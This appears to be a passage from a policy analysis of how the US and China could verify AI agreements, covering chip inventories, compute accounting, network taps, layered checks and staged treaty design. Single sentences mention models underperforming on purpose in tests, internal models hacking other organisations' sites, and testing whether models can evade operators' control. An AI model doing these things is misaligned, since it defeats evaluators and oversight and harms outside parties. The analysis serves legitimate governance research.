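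Technology affects the trade-off too. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each one (its integration). Nuclear plants can serve either purpose, so inspectors need close access, but the plants are isolated enough that a visit reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Cyber weapons and satellites are hard to distinguish from civilian technology and are also widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where arms control almost always failed.

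They expect AI to fall into the dead zone and think the obstacles to controlling it will be insurmountable. Their argument is strongest for military applications, since an inspector might have to read a targeting system's code to distinguish it from civilian software. A training cap would limit the use of specialised chips, which are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. But a chip looks the same whatever it is computing, and one data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an intelligence agency. Counting chips should therefore be much easier to negotiate than checking what they do.

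Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could regulate harmful behaviour instead of the technology itself. Verifying this would require less access, but governments could respond only after the damage was done. That would help little if the danger came from building a system at all.

### Reading an alarm

Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out false alarms, but real monitoring equipment produces them. Suppose an alarm sounds in 90 per cent of cases where a state is cheating and in 5 per cent of cases where it is complying. If a government's prior suspicion, the chance it gave to cheating beforehand, was c, an alarm should raise it to

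0.9c / [0.9c + 0.05(1 − c)].

If the prior suspicion of cheating is 5 per cent, 50 out of 1,000 cases would involve cheating. An alarm that detects 90 per cent of cheating and goes off in 5 per cent of innocent cases would go off in 45 of those 50 cases and in about 48 of the 950 innocent ones, so the chance that an alarm means cheating is only 49 per cent. If the prior suspicion is 30 per cent, the alarm would go off in 270 guilty cases and 35 innocent ones, and the chance is 89 per cent.

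A state's bad record changes how other governments interpret the same evidence. A government might respond to an alarm about a trusted partner by asking for another inspection, but end the agreement if the same alarm concerned a distrusted one. That is reasonable, but it weakens the distrusted state's incentive to comply, because complying gives it less protection from punishment.

If monitoring raises no alarm, officials' suspicion of cheating should fall from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent, but only if they believe the monitoring is good. If they think it catches only 10 per cent of cheating, their suspicion should fall only to 29 per cent. In 2002, American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes, but this didn't reassure them because Iraq had been skilled at hiding such programmes before.

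Reducing false alarms can be more useful than catching more cheats. In the case that starts with 5 per cent suspicion, raising the detection rate from 90 to 99 per cent would increase the probability that an alarm reflects real cheating only from 49 to 51 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 83 per cent. At the original rates, a second alarm from an independent source would raise it to 94 per cent.

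In AI monitoring, a record that fails to match could result from cheating, faulty hardware or a mistake in the checking software. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a monitoring design, points out that a government that cheats could blame a malfunction, but that treating every malfunction as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. It proposes testing the equipment beforehand to learn which errors are common. The two sides would also agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice.

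### Where the chips are

A cap on training needs an inventory of the chips that could be used to break it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method that governments could use immediately. A state declares its data centres, and foreign inspectors visit them, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This exposes the location, size and layout of each site, which a military might prefer to hide.

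A chip could also report its own location by answering coded messages from servers in known places, because the delay limits how far away it could be. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This reveals only an approximate location and needs no visits. But it requires new chips or an extra processor beside existing ones, and it depends on protecting a secret key inside the chip from a well-resourced government.

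Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Advances in distributed training, which splits one run among several sites, may let a state avoid building one large, conspicuous facility. Chip factories are few and easier to watch. But tracking can't account for chips missing from the first inventory, so an incomplete declaration could undermine the system for years.

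A treaty would also have to specify which chips it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) analyses ways to enforce a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. It covers specialised AI chips but not the graphics cards and ordinary processors in consumer machines, and it leaves open whether those could also be used in a violation. It assesses only technical feasibility, so a method it rates as feasible could still fail if either government refused to admit inspectors.

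### Whether a large training run is under way

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know how the chips are used. The main method is compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator declares how it has used its chips and verifiers check that those uses leave too little chip time for a banned run.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and verifiers confirm permitted uses for 6.9 million of them. If a banned run needs 5 million chip-hours, the site would take almost 17 months to complete it using the unexplained 300,000 a month. But ten such sites working together could complete it in less than two months, or in less than one if better algorithms halved the computing power needed.

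A verifier can check a declared use by rerunning part of the job and comparing the results. This needs the original code and data, so both governments would have to trust the computers that do the rerun, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. Measuring a data centre's power use is less intrusive, but power readings alone can't easily distinguish training from other work if a government is trying to make them look alike.

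Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The group could then serve users but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. Setting this limit requires physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, but no access to code.

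A secure processor attached to each AI chip could also save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with, and would destroy the chip in response to tampering. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of these flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) in less than two years. Seventeen months later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still listed verification by FlexHEG as needing research and development. It gave the same rating to meters that count a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of training and hardware off-switches, which it describes as the tools treaty verification needs most. The tools closest to deployment mainly monitor chips or help governments with administrative enforcement.

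Even a perfect check on large training runs could miss other sources of progress, because developers also improve models after the main run and better algorithms get more from the same chips. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a durable halt to the most dangerous development would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, so that progress in one didn't cancel out limits on another. Research leaves inspectors much less to count than training runs do, because it takes place in people's heads and on ordinary computers.

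### Which model is running

An agreement might restrict companies to using approved models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* explains how a verifier could check compliance without seeing the models or users' data.

Devices called network taps copy the data passing between machines and calculate a hash of it, a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the contents. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must load the matching data into an isolated computer. That computer repeats the original computation and reports only the answer to a question both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether an approved model produced the output.

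Neither government would have to trust the other's chips, because each could supply its own devices and compare the results. But guards, cameras or sensors would have to protect the equipment from tampering. The draft's target is a system that costs less than a tenth of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth, and that governments could install within weeks or months. Nobody has yet built the full design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also presents a schematic design, for a gateway that would record a data centre's traffic.

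Repeating a job exactly is hard because the same model can give slightly different results on the same input when machines round numbers or order calculations differently. A strict comparison would cause false alarms, but a loose one might let a different model pass.

Engineers began testing parts of these systems on real hardware in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing has installed verification equipment on racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

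These are useful steps, but a rack is tiny compared with a data centre, and Amodo's account gives no detection or false alarm rates. Amodo also builds verification hardware, so it benefits from an optimistic account. The attackers' published results will be better evidence than the developers' descriptions.

Still fairly few people are working on the problem. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), where just over 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support tools for pacing AI development.

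### Whether test results are genuine

Governments might also agree that companies must test models for dangerous abilities before release. At present, the public mostly has to take the companies' word for the results. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong describes Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to initially restrict its Mythos model as a claim to the moral high ground that exposed a deeper problem in American safety governance. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief on how governments could check developers' claims, similarly argues that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight in any country.

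An outside tester first has to know that the model being tested is the one the company will release. A *trusted execution environment*, a protected area inside a chip, can help by running only code that both sides have approved, while hiding the model from the tester and the test questions from the company. Nvidia already sells chips with this feature. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined government, and the owner of a data centre has unlimited physical access to the chips inside it.

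Cryptography may offer a way around the secrecy problem, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare. One government could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the answer was correct, without revealing the data. This addresses Coe and Vaynman's trade-off because it separates evidence of compliance from other secrets. But it can't prove that the government supplied all its data or that no second model exists elsewhere.

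A genuine test result may still be weak evidence that a model is safe. Scher and Thiergart note that the science of testing models is at an early stage, and a model may perform below its real ability during a test. Verification can show that a model scored 20 per cent on a test of weapons knowledge, but not that a model with that score is safe.

### Combining imperfect checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends using several verification methods at once because each has weaknesses. It proposes six "layers", based on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. Three rely on technology: security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

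The table lists these layers along with the simpler methods that Scher and Thiergart describe. The entries on secrets are partly inferences from how each method works.

| Method | Access it needs | Secrets it could expose | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Visits and cameras | Size, location and layout of data centres | Usable now |
| Location reports from chips | New chips or an added processor | Approximate location | Needs better protection against tampering |
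| Security features inside chips | Chips both sides trust, perhaps replacing old ones | Models, data and code if the security fails | Some features on sale, but not secure enough against states |
| Network taps | Guarded devices on data-centre cables | Models and users' data if the protection fails | Small pilot in 2026 |
| Power sensors and repeated jobs | Sensors and a computing site both sides trust | Patterns of use, and samples of code and data | Research |
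| Limits on connections between chips | Visits and continued monitoring | Layout of the hardware | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Whistleblowers | A safe way for staff to report | Whatever staff disclose | Ready, but effectiveness unknown |
| Interviews | Meetings with staff | Whatever staff let slip | Ready, but effectiveness unknown |
| National intelligence | No permission | Whatever spies can find | In use, but effectiveness unknown |

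Several weak layers of verification can together catch most violations if they are independent. If each of the six layers has a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will. But if each also has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a compliant state will set off at least one alarm 26 per cent of the time. Requiring two alarms before acting cuts that figure to 3 per cent, but also cuts the chance of catching a violation to 58 per cent.

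Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, but one method of concealment could defeat several of them. Taps and power sensors work only at sites where someone has installed them. If a secret data centre escaped all three technical layers, the remaining three would detect it 66 per cent of the time in this example. Those three depend on people, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can keep its staff silent for a long time.

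The main studies seem to disagree about how much governments could verify today. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led by Oxford researchers, Harack, Trager and colleagues say that governments could now check an agreement to pool resources, but not rules about what data centres compute. They think five years of serious effort would make such rules verifiable, but they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then.

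Much of the difference comes from how much access each study assumes. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and argue that inspectors inside data centres can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that an agreement may have to cover it, so verification has to protect secrets from the start. They also assume that states can split training among small sites with little loss of efficiency. Their plan needs special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified and that could run checks on private data. Given how little the two governments trust each other, Harack and colleagues' assumptions look closer to what negotiators would face.

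In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods. Going by the names, inspections and audits belong under oversight, cryptographic evidence under proof, and controls on chips and data centres under infrastructure. They treat the three as complementary, say that the methods vary in maturity, and call for research that both countries can trust. Even a device that works perfectly is of no use to either government if its engineers suspect that the other country's designers left a way in.

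### Detection time and the technical lead

A check has to work before a breakout succeeds, so the technical gap between the two countries is a useful guide to how quickly it must work. Nobody can measure that gap exactly, but we can assume for illustration that the follower is about three months behind.

The true figure could be quite different, because companies in either country may have models they haven't released, and benchmark scores don't measure everything that matters to a military. Catching up could also take more or less than three months, depending on how many chips a secret project had. But if the gap is anywhere near that size, detection has to be fast.

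The table shows the monthly chance of detection needed to reach a given total chance before the lead ran out. The totals come from the earlier example with T = 15, where deterrence needed a q of about 0.67, or 0.95 if undetected cheating gave a permanent advantage.

| Chance of detection needed in total | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 31% a month | 17% a month | 9% a month |
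| 95% | 63% a month | 39% a month | 22% a month |

The random visits in the first example, which had an 18 per cent chance of exposing a violation each month, would just about reach the lower total with a six-month lead but fall well short with a three-month lead. Past intelligence work detected secret programmes far more slowly. If a programme has an even chance of staying hidden for four years, the chance of detecting it is about 1.4 per cent each month and only 4 per cent over three months.

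Governments also need time to interpret an alarm. If that takes two months of a three-month lead, inspectors have only one month to find the violation. Getting access to a data centre could use up the whole lead if it took as long as it did at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. States would therefore have to settle rights of access before anyone needed to use them.

Taps and sensors are the best candidates for quick detection because they record continuously, but they are among the least mature methods. Inspectors could count chips today, although a count doesn't show what the chips are computing. Whistleblowers and spies may learn of a violation within days or not for years.

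Slowing down cheating can help as much as detecting it sooner. If limits on the connections between chips stretched a secret run from three months to nine, monthly visits that each had an 18 per cent chance of detecting it would have an 83 per cent chance overall, up from 45 per cent. The visits would then be enough to deter cheating at T = 15, but still not if successful cheating brought a permanent advantage.

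## How narrow a first AI agreement should be

If inspectors can't reliably catch a secret training run within a few months, two governments that distrust each other can start with an agreement that doesn't depend on catching one. Proposals range from a hotline for warning each other about accidents to a worldwide halt on developing more capable AI. A narrow agreement is easier to sign but removes less of the danger, so its value depends partly on whether the governments are likely to expand it later.

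### Proposals from narrow to broad

The most modest proposal would set rules for the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, recommends a voluntary channel between civilian agencies. It would carry technical facts about malfunctions, stolen models, loss of control and misuse by non-state groups, but not attacks that one government blames on the other. Because the channel would be voluntary, a government could stay silent about an accident without breaking any rule.

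The channel would also require little information that companies don't already have to report at home. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, California law requires companies to report critical safety incidents, New York gives them about 72 hours to do so, and Chinese rules also require rapid reporting.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would test and regulate its own models for its own security, whatever the other does. The governments would exchange information about new threats and how to test for them, for example how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operators' control. Sheehan would share a technique that made models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary. The United States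 set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Under the proposal, binding agreements would be a bonus, and China could not trade safety measures for looser American controls on chip exports.

Under parallel action, officials would not have to believe each other's promises. Sheehan expects technical discussions to reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, which is easier to judge than whether it will act. Cheating is hardly possible because nobody has promised anything specific. But some precautions are worthwhile for each country only if both take them. Suppose a precaution places a burden of 3 units on the country that takes it and, by preventing accidents, benefits both countries by 2 units each. A country that takes it alone loses 1 unit overall, but if both take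 it, each gains 1. Under parallel action, neither would take it. Sheehan accepts that the approach may prove insufficient.

Joint technical research would go a little further. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work in four areas could advance dangerous AI, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm. It rates verification research and shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, as less risky than shared infrastructure or work on testing models. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know. Shared computers can serve almost any project, and a technique that draws out a model's full ability in a test can also improve the model.

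In joint research, the worst form of cheating would be sabotage. One side could hide a flaw in a jointly designed verification device and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest making designs open and rewarding anyone who finds such flaws. They did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so cooperation in a low-risk area may achieve little. Cooperation on verification research would probably be more useful, since a later cap on training would depend on it.

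Shared testing before release could mean exchanging test methods, running the same tests separately, or letting foreign experts test the models themselves. The last option requires far more trust because the experts may get privileged access to models and test systems. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that Chinese sources have suggested "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities, and advises Washington to coordinate with its allies before considering it. A state could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. It is also unclear who would run the tests, since Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) found in June that neither government had yet combined skill in testing models with authority over national security.

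A cap on training compute would restrain AI development directly. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines NATO's members and China agreeing to a cap and raising it in steps as the risks become manageable. The scenario assumes that no member can switch off another's chips, so members would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The evidence on how much a violation would damage a state's reputation is uncertain, so reputation is a weak basis for a commitment this demanding.

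The broadest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation whose researchers fear that superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead it and press other countries to join. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval for runs above 10²². Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the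 treaty's checks.

Scher and colleagues assume that the members distrust each other, and they propose severe remedies for cheating. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the treaty's Executive Council calling for an inspection. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could sabotage or bomb the data centres of a country trying to build superintelligence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. To leave the treaty, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

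But the council would start with only the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Between those two countries, the draft therefore depends on each side's intelligence services and, as a last resort, on threats against a nuclear power.

### The case for starting narrow

Narrowing an agreement reduces the temptation to cheat, but also the reward for complying. If T − R and R − P both shrink to a quarter of their size, the detection probability needed to deter cheating stays the same. If P − S shrinks in the same proportion, the level of trust needed to sign also stays the same.

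The size of an agreement does matter when a state has something to lose outside it. With T = 15 and a detection probability of 0.3, a state complies only if its reputation loss F is at least about 24. If the agreement is a quarter of the size, an F of about 6 is enough. A state with too little reputation at stake to comply with a full cap could therefore still comply with a modest one, although other governments may also care less about a breach of a small promise.

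Narrowing an agreement helps more if negotiators remove the parts where betrayal would hurt most. A government that shares a test method and gets nothing back loses little, while one that stops training AI while its rival continues could fall permanently behind. A narrower agreement can also be easier to check. A research ban, for example, would require inspectors to track people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, but that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

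Narrow talks may also last longer. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren cite U.S.-China military consultations on safety at sea as a model. They conclude that the two countries can keep such a dialogue going if they meet regularly, limit its scope and both find it useful.

American politics also currently favours modest aims. The Center for American Progress quotes Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the dialogue to aim for some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat the dialogue as an arms control negotiation.

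### What a narrow agreement leaves out

Good behaviour that requires almost no sacrifice from a partner is weak evidence of its sincerity. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing would keep a training cap. If a sincere government has a 95 per cent chance of running the incident channel properly, and an insincere one has a 90 per cent chance, then seeing Beijing run the channel properly raises Washington's estimate only to 21 per cent.

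Activity can also shift to whatever an agreement does not restrict. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and the leading navies then competed in building heavy cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit. A rule about testing AI models before release could miss models that companies use only internally. The Center for American Progress recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. Finke notes that a compute cap would leave data and algorithms unrestricted.

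Scher and colleagues argue that waiting could make a halt much harder. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once a dangerous one exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training. In the meantime, chips spread to more places and governments may build secret facilities.

Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, largely because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. They cite an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. After three years of algorithmic progress at the estimated rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 27 days. Inspectors would then have to monitor much smaller groups of computers, and eventually perhaps consumer machines.

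Gan's model of an AI pause gives another reason to hurry. In the model, a follower with as much computing power as the paused leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If China's computing power caught up while the two governments were still exchanging test methods, a later pause would be harder to enforce. Adding duties can also strengthen an agreement in the model, where a pause can last 25.5 months instead of about 19 if both sides carry out verified safety research during it.

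These are good reasons to move quickly, but they don't make a broad treaty easier to sign. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their draft did not exist in 2025. They also describe, as a hypothetical, a staged path that starts with joint declarations and information sharing and only later reaches the full ban. They therefore disagree with Sheehan partly about how much time is left. If AI systems will soon automate most AI research, governments might still be in the early stages when the danger arrives.

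### Do narrow agreements grow?

Agreements can grow by adding members or duties. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) studied how founders add members, using the history of the European Union and 20 environmental agreements. They argue that founders can achieve deeper cooperation by admitting states in sequence, according to those states' preferences.

Suppose five states would accept pollution cuts of up to 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. If all five have to agree at the start, they can agree on a cut of only 10 per cent. If the two most willing states begin alone, they can agree on 40 per cent and admit the others as they become willing to match it.

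This argument supports starting with few members and demanding terms rather than modest ones. It also assumes that the founders can safely leave reluctant states out. The United States and China can't safely leave each other out, because the one outside the agreement could overtake the one that held back. The theory is more useful for deciding how a bilateral agreement should later expand. The Carnegie researcher Singer (2026) similarly thinks that global measures, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, will need these two countries to build the foundation.

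The ozone treaties are the best-known example of an agreement whose obligations grew over time. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to cooperate on research and exchange information, but set no limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Two months later, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals responsible, over about a decade. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely.

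It is uncertain how much of this the Vienna Convention caused. Governments had tried to agree on limits before the Vienna meeting, and a resolution passed there called for more talks. The Antarctic findings and the prospect of profitable substitutes for CFCs also made cuts more attractive. The Montreal Protocol's own terms later helped members tighten it. It required regular scientific reviews and let a large majority of members speed up cuts in chemicals it already covered, without every country having to ratify a new treaty.

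Even this success took five years to go from a promise of research to an agreed ban. If the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling threefold a year, it will fall 243-fold in five years.

A nuclear case is closer to the problem of verifying AI limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but American doubts about verification delayed its ratification. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They agreed on new verification terms in 1990, and the treaty took effect that year. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as cooperation that helped advance arms control. US-Soviet relations were also improving for other reasons, so the experiment was probably only part of the cause.

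Decades after Washington and Beijing opened their leaders' and defence hotlines, neither is a dependable way to reach the other side in a crisis. According to Karson and Koh, calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after the embassy bombing of 1999 and again in 2001, when an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. They add that China left the defence line unused during the disputes over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and a Chinese balloon in 2023. Calls on that line also require 48 hours' notice.

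The Biological Weapons Convention has also gained few new duties. Its members have used their reviews every five years to add non-binding confidence-building measures, but negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001.

A few cases can't show how often agreements deepen, especially since the Montreal Protocol is famous because it did. But in both the ozone and nuclear cases, new evidence helped resolve a doubt that had held governments back. A hotline only carries messages, so even regular use would not show whether inspectors could verify a limit. Governments that want an AI agreement to grow could include both experiments to answer such questions and dates for reviewing the results. They could also start with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" and expand it over time, as the Center for American Progress suggests.

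### A test for the first step

A first agreement should be narrow enough that a government could survive its partner's betrayal, but it should still require concessions that an insincere partner would hesitate to make.

The trust threshold for signing, rearranged, shows how large a loss a government can risk. If G is its gain when both sides comply (R − P), L its loss when only the other side cheats (P − S), and t its trust in the other side, signing is worthwhile as long as

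L ≤ Gt/(1 − t).

If a government sees a 20 per cent chance that the other state will comply, its possible loss can be no more than a quarter of its possible gain. At 50 per cent, the loss can equal the gain. The government must also be able to recover from the loss, however unlikely that loss seems, because otherwise it could not respond to the betrayal.

To see how costly the step must be, consider a state that plans to behave well now and cheat on a larger agreement later. Good behaviour in the first step costs it K, and cheating on the larger agreement would bring it V. If the chance that a larger agreement follows is w, pretending pays as long as

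K < wV.

If a larger agreement would be worth 10 to a state (V = 10) and the state has an even chance of getting it (w = 0.5), the state has reason to hesitate to pretend to cooperate only if good behaviour means giving up more than 5. Promising a large agreement soon raises wV and makes pretending more attractive, which is one reason to raise the stakes gradually.

A step that keeps insincere states out of an agreement must burden a sincere state much less, or the sincere state will stay out too. Inspections of data centres can meet this condition because they most burden a state that plans a hidden training run.

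The table applies both conditions to the proposals. The answers are rough judgements, since nobody has measured K, V or L.

| Proposal | Could a government survive a betrayal? | Would an insincere state hesitate? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes; it would miss a warning or receive a false one | No; good behaviour costs almost nothing |
| AI safety in parallel | Yes; its own safety measures would still help it | No; each country does only what suits it |
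| Joint work on verification and protocols | Yes, if the designs are open | Not until tests move to real data centres |
| Shared testing before release | Yes for test methods; less certain if foreign experts get access to models | Perhaps, if experts can test the newest models |
| Cap on training compute | Doubtful if cheating stays hidden for months | Yes, if inspectors can verify it |
| Draft treaty to halt advances towards superintelligence | Doubtful; one secret success could be decisive | Yes, if inspectors can find hidden chips and research |

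None of the proposals clearly meets both conditions as it stands, but negotiators could improve some of them. If reporting through the incident channel were compulsory, then whenever an incident became public, each government could check whether it had been warned. Staying silent would then carry a small risk. Publishing safety research is another low-risk option. The Center for American Progress thinks some of it would be worth publishing even if China didn't reciprocate, because it could make Chinese models safer. But publishing on those terms would reveal little about China, because it wouldn't depend on anything China did.

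The best candidate for a first step combines measures from the middle of Scher and colleagues' staged path. The two governments would confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of their data centres and give notice of major training runs. They would also test ways of verifying chip use, which they could do at a few sites, much as American and Soviet scientists tested their instruments in 1988.

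If one government cheated on this exchange, the other would have given up some secrets but kept its technical position, because it would not have stopped training. An insincere government would have to either declare sites it might want for a secret training run or omit them and risk exposure by foreign intelligence. The exchange would therefore be a poor test of sincerity if neither government was likely to find an undeclared site.

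Suppose sincere governments would accept such an exchange half the time and insincere ones a fifth of the time. If Washington began with 20 per cent trust, Beijing's acceptance would raise it to 38 per cent, just above the one-third threshold for signing a larger agreement with R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A refusal would lower Washington's trust only to 14 per cent, because even a sincere Chinese government might fear that the United States would use the list to choose targets in a war.

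## Provisions that make cheating unprofitable

If Washington and Beijing exchanged lists of data centres, either could keep the other's list and do nothing more. Negotiators can make such behaviour unprofitable by choosing terms that reduce what a cheater gains or increase what it loses. Each of these terms depends on some government acting at the right moment, which is usually its weak point.

### Punishments a government would carry out

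Written penalties are much rarer in security treaties than in economic ones. In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos (2012) examined a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations treaty register and found punishment provisions in 77 of them, or 33 per cent. The share was 46 per cent for economic agreements and 17 per cent (8 of 47) for security agreements. Only six agreements in the whole sample offered help to members that struggled to comply, and only one offered a reward.

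Even 17 per cent overstates how common punishment provisions are, because Koremenos counts a right to complain to the UN Security Council as one. The Biological Weapons Convention qualifies on that basis, even though the Soviet Union could veto Council action against itself. The United States and China also have vetoes, so a right of complaint would add little to an AI agreement between them.

Koremenos argues that states sometimes leave penalties out on purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains none, even though its members face a strong temptation to cheat. She thinks they understand that others may punish them anyway. To find similar cases, she proposes using each treaty's circumstances to predict whether it should contain penalties, then studying the treaties that should but don't. These could also include treaties whose negotiators wanted penalties but couldn't agree on any.

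A written penalty deters a state only if that state believes it will be imposed. The economist Scott Barrett, whom Helfer (2005) quotes in *Exiting Treaties*, wrote that a threat to leave a treaty can be powerful "provided of course that the threat is credible". A threat is credible if the government that made it would still choose to carry it out after a violation, when deterrence has already failed.

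Suppose sanctions would also hurt the punisher, leaving it with 0 a year instead of the 1 it would get with no agreement. If one year of sanctions brought the cheater back into compliance, the punisher would have good reason to impose them, because it would give up 1 and then gain 2 in every later year (R − P, with R = 3 and P = 1), which is worth 18 at δ = 0.9. But if the agreement could not be revived, the punisher would lose 1 in each year of sanctions and recover nothing. It might continue to deter other states, but the cheater could reasonably expect it to give up. Permanent punishment is therefore the strongest deterrent in theory, but often the least credible.

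### Exchange in stages

Helfer describes a form of cheating in which a state receives what its partners promised and withdraws from the agreement before doing its own part. In 2005 he gave Iran as an example, because a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can build civilian nuclear plants with foreign help, withdraw on 90 days' notice, and then use the plants for weapons.

Splitting the exchange into small steps reduces this danger. Suppose each side gives up 10 and receives 20. If they do it all at once, a government that fails to deliver saves 10 and has nothing further to lose. If they do it in ten equal steps, a government that stops delivering at the third saves 1 and forfeits a net gain of 7 from the remaining steps. The tenth step is the weak point because a government that fails to deliver then has nothing left to forfeit. If both sides expect this, they may also hesitate at the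 ninth. An exchange that both sides renew every few months, with no fixed end, avoids this problem.

For data centres, each government could declare the sites in one region and admit inspectors before either declared more. The process would continue only while both kept taking their turns, so either could stop it. The method works less well for information than for money or goods, because a government can't make the location of a sensitive site secret again after disclosing it. The most sensitive declarations should therefore come late, when both sides have more evidence about each other.

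### Matched suspension

If one party breaks a duty, the other can suspend a similar duty of its own until the breach ends. International law permits this after a serious violation, but Helfer explains that it restricts the practice to prevent a cycle of breach and counter-breach. Suspension doesn't require an outside body to act, so it suits an agreement between two powers that would not accept a judge.

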